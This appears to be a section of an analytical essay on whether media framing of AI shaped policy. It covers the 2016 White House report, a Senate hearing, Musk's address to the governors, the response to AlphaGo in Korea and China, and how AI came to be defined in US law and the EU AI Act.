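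### The White House report of October 2016

The most careful government text of the period was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published in October 2016. It described people as choosing the data, the model and the objective in machine learning, and did not describe machines as teaching themselves.

The council called artificial general intelligence "General AI" and did not expect it for decades. It summarised the idea of an intelligence explosion, noting that science fiction had long told such stories and that "some influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to the fears. It concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

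The council also supported this conclusion by arguing that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with existing risks to security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term ones. That argument is sensible for the near term, but a government cannot use it to judge when the near term is over. In a covering letter, two White House officials called broad, human-level machine intelligence very unlikely within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed, and some forecasters now expect it within a few more.

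The council also asked researchers which signs would show that General AI was approaching. The researchers suggested watching for systems that handle broader and less structured tasks, and for one method that does the work of several. Language models showed both signs within about seven years.

The White House received complaints about the press when it asked the public for comments on AI. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints extracts from the 161 responses. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI.) Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, which non-specialists had promoted in the popular media. He thought successes such as AlphaGo had created a "false perception" that AI systems had general, human-level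 intelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for another society of AI researchers, blamed the media for featuring "celebrity non-experts". The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

The same researchers still wanted the government to address safety. Smith's association asked it to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering, and to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. Others, including Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, listed research problems, such as how to stop a system from resisting interruption. MIRI, which took the long-term risk more seriously than most, called the final report "very promising".

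This case offers one of the four kinds of evidence, citation. The council mentioned fiction and famous warnings only to set them aside, and its conclusion matched what the researchers' societies had told it. If press coverage affected the report at all, it probably did so by making experts keen to correct the coverage. President Obama seems to have heard the warnings in person. He told *Wired* that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk", and thought there was some prudence in watching for signs of general intelligence.

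Bill Hibbard, who wrote a 2002 book on superintelligent machines, complained in SSEC's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the report underestimated AI, which he thought made its recommendations on transparency weak. In *White House*, a PCMag story about the same report, Mlot (2016) began by recalling what "the movies have taught us" and told readers not to worry about killer robots.

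### The Senate hearing of November 2016

Seven weeks later, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the first congressional hearing devoted to AI. In his opening statement, he quoted the *Wall Street Journal* on how eager Chinese internet companies were to compete with American ones in AI, and warned that ceding the lead would harm national security. The full statement, in his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, does not mention killer robots.

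The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) reports that Cruz invoked the fictional Skynet in his questions and asked whether Musk was right to worry that people might be "summoning the demon". The witnesses saw no imminent threat, but all agreed that it was time to start thinking about the dangers. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, called AI systems "idiot savants" at best. According to Inverse, Senator Bill Nelson also cited Musk, referring to a television interview about robots taking people's jobs.

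The senators cited the press, a film and a celebrity, but the citations had no visible effect on policy. The advice they heard most often was to spend more on basic research. Later witnesses opened their testimony with such references. In a transcript held by the National Security Archive, one witness quotes Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon and a *Newsweek* headline about AI wiping out humanity, then dismisses both with a joke by the roboticist Rodney Brooks about closing the door on the Terminator.

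By 2023, senators could raise alarm about AI without relying on the press. Richard Blumenthal opened one hearing with an AI imitation of his voice reading words that ChatGPT had written. At the next hearing, he said the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary" (U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*).

### Musk's speech to the governors

On 15 July 2017 Musk gave the state governors a more specific proposal than the headlines suggested. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he argued in four steps:

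1. Governments normally regulate an industry after years of accidents and public outcry.
2. That works for cars, aircraft and drugs, because their accidents do not threaten society as a whole.
3. AI does threaten society as a whole, so waiting for the accident would be too late.
4. Companies cannot slow down by themselves, because a competitor would crush them, so a regulator has to make all of them pause until it is satisfied that AI is safe.

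The last step is sound economics if the third is true. Musk's evidence for the third was his own exposure to "the most cutting edge AI", which the governors could not check. The Nevada Independent reports that he also mentioned machines that beat people at video games and learned to walk in hours. Both were press stories, and the walking story gave only how many hours the training took, like the headlines about AlphaZero's four hours of chess. Neither feat is much evidence of a danger to civilisation.

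Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, interpreted Musk's speech as a call for swift and decisive intervention. But Musk was more modest when John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Doug Ducey of Arizona pressed him for specifics, answering that government first needed to understand the technology better, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*.

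In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017), some AI specialists told Discover magazine that they disagreed with Musk. Oren Etzioni called Musk's worry a distraction from concerns about jobs and weapons. Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, called the remarks alarmist because most of the 300 researchers he had surveyed put human-level machines at least 50 years away. But Walsh wanted immediate regulation of "the stupid AI we have today", such as biased algorithms and weapons.

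Hickenlooper told Connecticut Public (2017) that he had thought about the speech more than about anything else he heard that weekend. Ducey, who had spent his time in office cutting regulations, was surprised that Musk wanted new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Hickenlooper was responding to a famous man speaking in the same room, so the case supports Galanos's argument about borrowed authority better than it supports any argument about reporters' wording.

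There is little sign that these descriptions influenced legislation. Colorado's 2024 AI law dealt with discrimination in automated decisions. When Republican governors asked Congress in 2025 to drop a provision that threatened state AI laws, their examples of such laws included copyright rules in Arkansas.

### South Korea and China after AlphaGo

The evidence from timing is strongest for AlphaGo. Its match against Lee Sedol in Seoul ended on 15 March 2016, and two days later the South Korean government announced that it would invest a trillion won, then about 860 million dollars, in AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye also drew the connection herself, saying the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late.

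A five-year budget and a research centre with six large companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, are hard to arrange in two days. The match more likely sped up plans that officials already had and gave Park an occasion to announce them. It probably affected the date and size of the announcement.

China's State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo in 2016 had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, later called AlphaGo the country's "Sputnik moment".

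Rival explanations are stronger in China's case. The government had named AI among its industrial priorities in July 2015, eight months before the Seoul match, and issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016. The 2017 plan described other leading countries as making AI a national strategy, and the White House had published its reports the previous October. Chinese companies were already competing hard, according to the newspaper article that Cruz quoted to the Senate. The authorities also blocked live broadcasts of Ke Jie's match, so it is unlikely that they were responding to public excitement.

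In both countries the government reacted to an event, not to the wording of the coverage. Lee lost in front of a huge television audience, and a plain report that Google's engineers had trained a program to beat him would have been just as shocking. Reporters could not fairly have called that version of the program self-taught, since it had first learned from human games. Both governments concluded that they needed more AI, and sooner, which was the reverse of what critics of alarming coverage had feared.

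### What the House of Lords made of the press

The House of Lords committee that criticised Britain's definition of autonomous weapons in April 2018 also heard from AI researchers that the public had an unduly negative view of AI. The researchers blamed this largely on Hollywood and sensational, inaccurate reporting. Some feared that this drew attention to remote threats such as superintelligence and away from immediate ones.

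The committee agreed only in part. It called the coverage extensive and important, but found that it "occasionally can be sensationalist". It did not think the government should interfere with reporting or try to promote an entirely positive view of AI. It advised ministers to build public trust and explain the risks.

This testimony is second-hand, since the researchers were describing the public's beliefs and not their own, and surveys of the period give their explanation little support. The committee itself was clearly wary of the press. It took its working definition from the government's industrial strategy, which described AI as technologies able to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. The committee added that AI systems today usually have the capacity "to learn or adapt to new experiences or stimuli".

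### How policy documents defined AI

Policy documents often defined AI by comparing it with people, as that definition does. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) tested whether AI researchers did the same. They sorted definitions using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, based on whether a definition concerns thinking or behaviour, and whether it measures the machine against people or against an ideal, such as reaching a goal.

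| | Measured against people | Measured against an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Doing things that require intelligence when people do them (Alan Turing Institute) | Analysing the environment and acting, with some autonomy, to achieve goals (European Commission) |
| Thinking | Imitating human intelligence processes (Deutsche Telekom) | Programming that learns and adapts (Google) |

AI researchers, recruited mainly through mailing lists, took part in two surveys in May and July 2019. In the first, 98 researchers said whether they considered each of six technologies to be AI. Ninety-three per cent counted Siri, 80 per cent automatic number-plate readers, 74 per cent software that compares police photographs, 60 per cent the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, 11 per cent an infrared camera and none a pair of binoculars. Eighteen of these researchers also wrote a definition of AI, and 72 per cent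 of those definitions used an ideal. In the second survey, 86 researchers chose among ready-made definitions, and 65 per cent picked one based on an ideal.

To study definitions of AI in policy, Krafft and colleagues took 40 English-language documents from a list of AI ethics guidelines kept by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit. Fifteen gave recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the others, 57 per cent compared AI with human thought or behaviour. In a cruder check, the word "human" appeared in 62 per cent of the policy definitions and 28 per cent of the researchers'.

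The first survey also asked which issues were relevant to AI research and development.

| Issue | Researchers who agreed it was relevant |
|---|---|
| Oppression and discrimination | 83% |
| Economic inequality | 82% |
| Existential threat to humanity | 42% |

Krafft and colleagues concluded that human-like definitions fit hypothetical future machines better than present ones, so regulators who use them may neglect systems already in use. Their example came from earlier work in Seattle, where they had found that city employees did not think of number-plate readers as AI. Employees who hold that view will not apply AI rules to the readers.

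The gap in definitions is plausible but less certain than it looks from the percentages. Only about two dozen policy documents contained a definition, so 57 per cent means 13 or 14 of them. With only 18 definitions from researchers for comparison, a difference that large would turn up by chance roughly one time in ten. The second survey makes chance a less likely explanation, as do repeat surveys of 108 and 44 researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts. But the volunteers in all four surveys may not represent the field, and the two people who sorted the researchers' written definitions initially agreed on only 56 per cent of them.

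The link from definitions to neglect is an inference that Krafft and colleagues did not test, since they did not count which issues the policy documents discussed. Also, 42 per cent of researchers thought existential threats worth considering in AI research, which is more than the word "hypothetical" suggests.

The gap is also not evidence that the press caused it. The field's founders were already comparing machines to humans in 1955, when they proposed to make machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Companies and research institutes wrote many of the documents, and they did not need reporters to suggest the comparison. Microsoft described AI as "capable of learning from experience, much as people do". The study is evidence only of shared wording, and the AI field itself is a better-documented source of that wording than newspapers are.

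### From a textbook into American law

Congress wrote its first definition of AI into the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2019 fiscal year, which became law in August 2018. A system needs to meet only one of the definition's five parts. The first part, which reads like a headline, covers any artificial system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that can "learn from experience and improve performance" when exposed to data.

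Much of the rest can be traced to the White House report, which summarised, with examples, the textbook scheme that Krafft and colleagues later used. Those examples reappear in the act.

| White House report, 2016, after Russell and Norvig | Defense act, 2018 |
|---|---|
| Systems that think like humans, such as cognitive architectures and neural networks | Systems designed to think or act like a human, including cognitive architectures and neural networks |
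| Systems that act rationally, such as software agents and embodied robots that achieve goals by perceiving, planning and reasoning | Systems designed to act rationally, including software agents and embodied robots that achieve goals by the same means |

The intermediate step was a bill that Senator Maria Cantwell and others introduced in December 2017. It included a sentence stating that the more human-like a system was at its tasks, the more it could be said to use AI. Congress never passed the bill, and it left that sentence out of the later act.

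The phrase about learning also has an academic precedent. In a 1997 textbook, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon defined a program as learning from experience if its performance at some task improves with experience. "Without significant human oversight" is harder to trace, though it resembles the Pentagon's 2012 wording on weapons that act without further human intervention. So the act uses some of the same words as the press, but its drafters probably took most of them from textbooks and officials.

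The phrase about oversight had little practical effect, because a closely supervised system can qualify under any of the other parts of the definition. In 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies that the definition covers systems with or without human oversight. By then Congress had adopted a second definition, in a law on AI research that took effect in January 2021. This one explicitly mentioned people's role, describing AI as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives".

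### "Autonomy" and "adaptiveness" in the EU AI Act

Congress took that second definition almost word for word from a 2019 text by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Krafft and colleagues had recommended the OECD's version because it covered number-plate readers and made clear that people set AI's goals. In November 2023 the OECD replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", partly because language models pick up some objectives from human text and feedback without anyone writing them down.

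The EU's AI Act of 2024 follows the revised version. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may show "adaptiveness" after release, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The preamble describes adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities" that let the system change while in use.

The European Parliament had used very similar terms in 2017, and had also made self-learning optional, but the AI Act did not take its wording directly from that text. The Commission's first draft of the act, in April 2021, defined AI by a list of programming techniques and mentioned neither autonomy nor adaptiveness. Negotiators added those terms later, partly to match the OECD's definition, which is enough to explain the similarity.

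The Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025 that give both words much more modest meanings than they suggest. The autonomy requirement excludes only systems that need full manual control by a person. A program that calculates a result by itself after someone types in data has enough autonomy to count. Adaptiveness is not required.

Making self-learning optional was essential because most AI products learn only before release. A law that took the term literally would have exempted nearly all of them, including ChatGPT. The guidelines distinguish AI from ordinary software mainly by inference, the ability to work out how to produce an output. They exclude, for example, a traditional chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a formula its programmers wrote. AlphaZero, which learned to score positions through training, would be covered. The courts have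 the final say and are not bound by the guidelines.

The Parliament had raised the idea of electronic persons while considering who should be liable when a machine that learns causes harm. The EU answered that question in its new product liability directive, which covers products, including software, sold from 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
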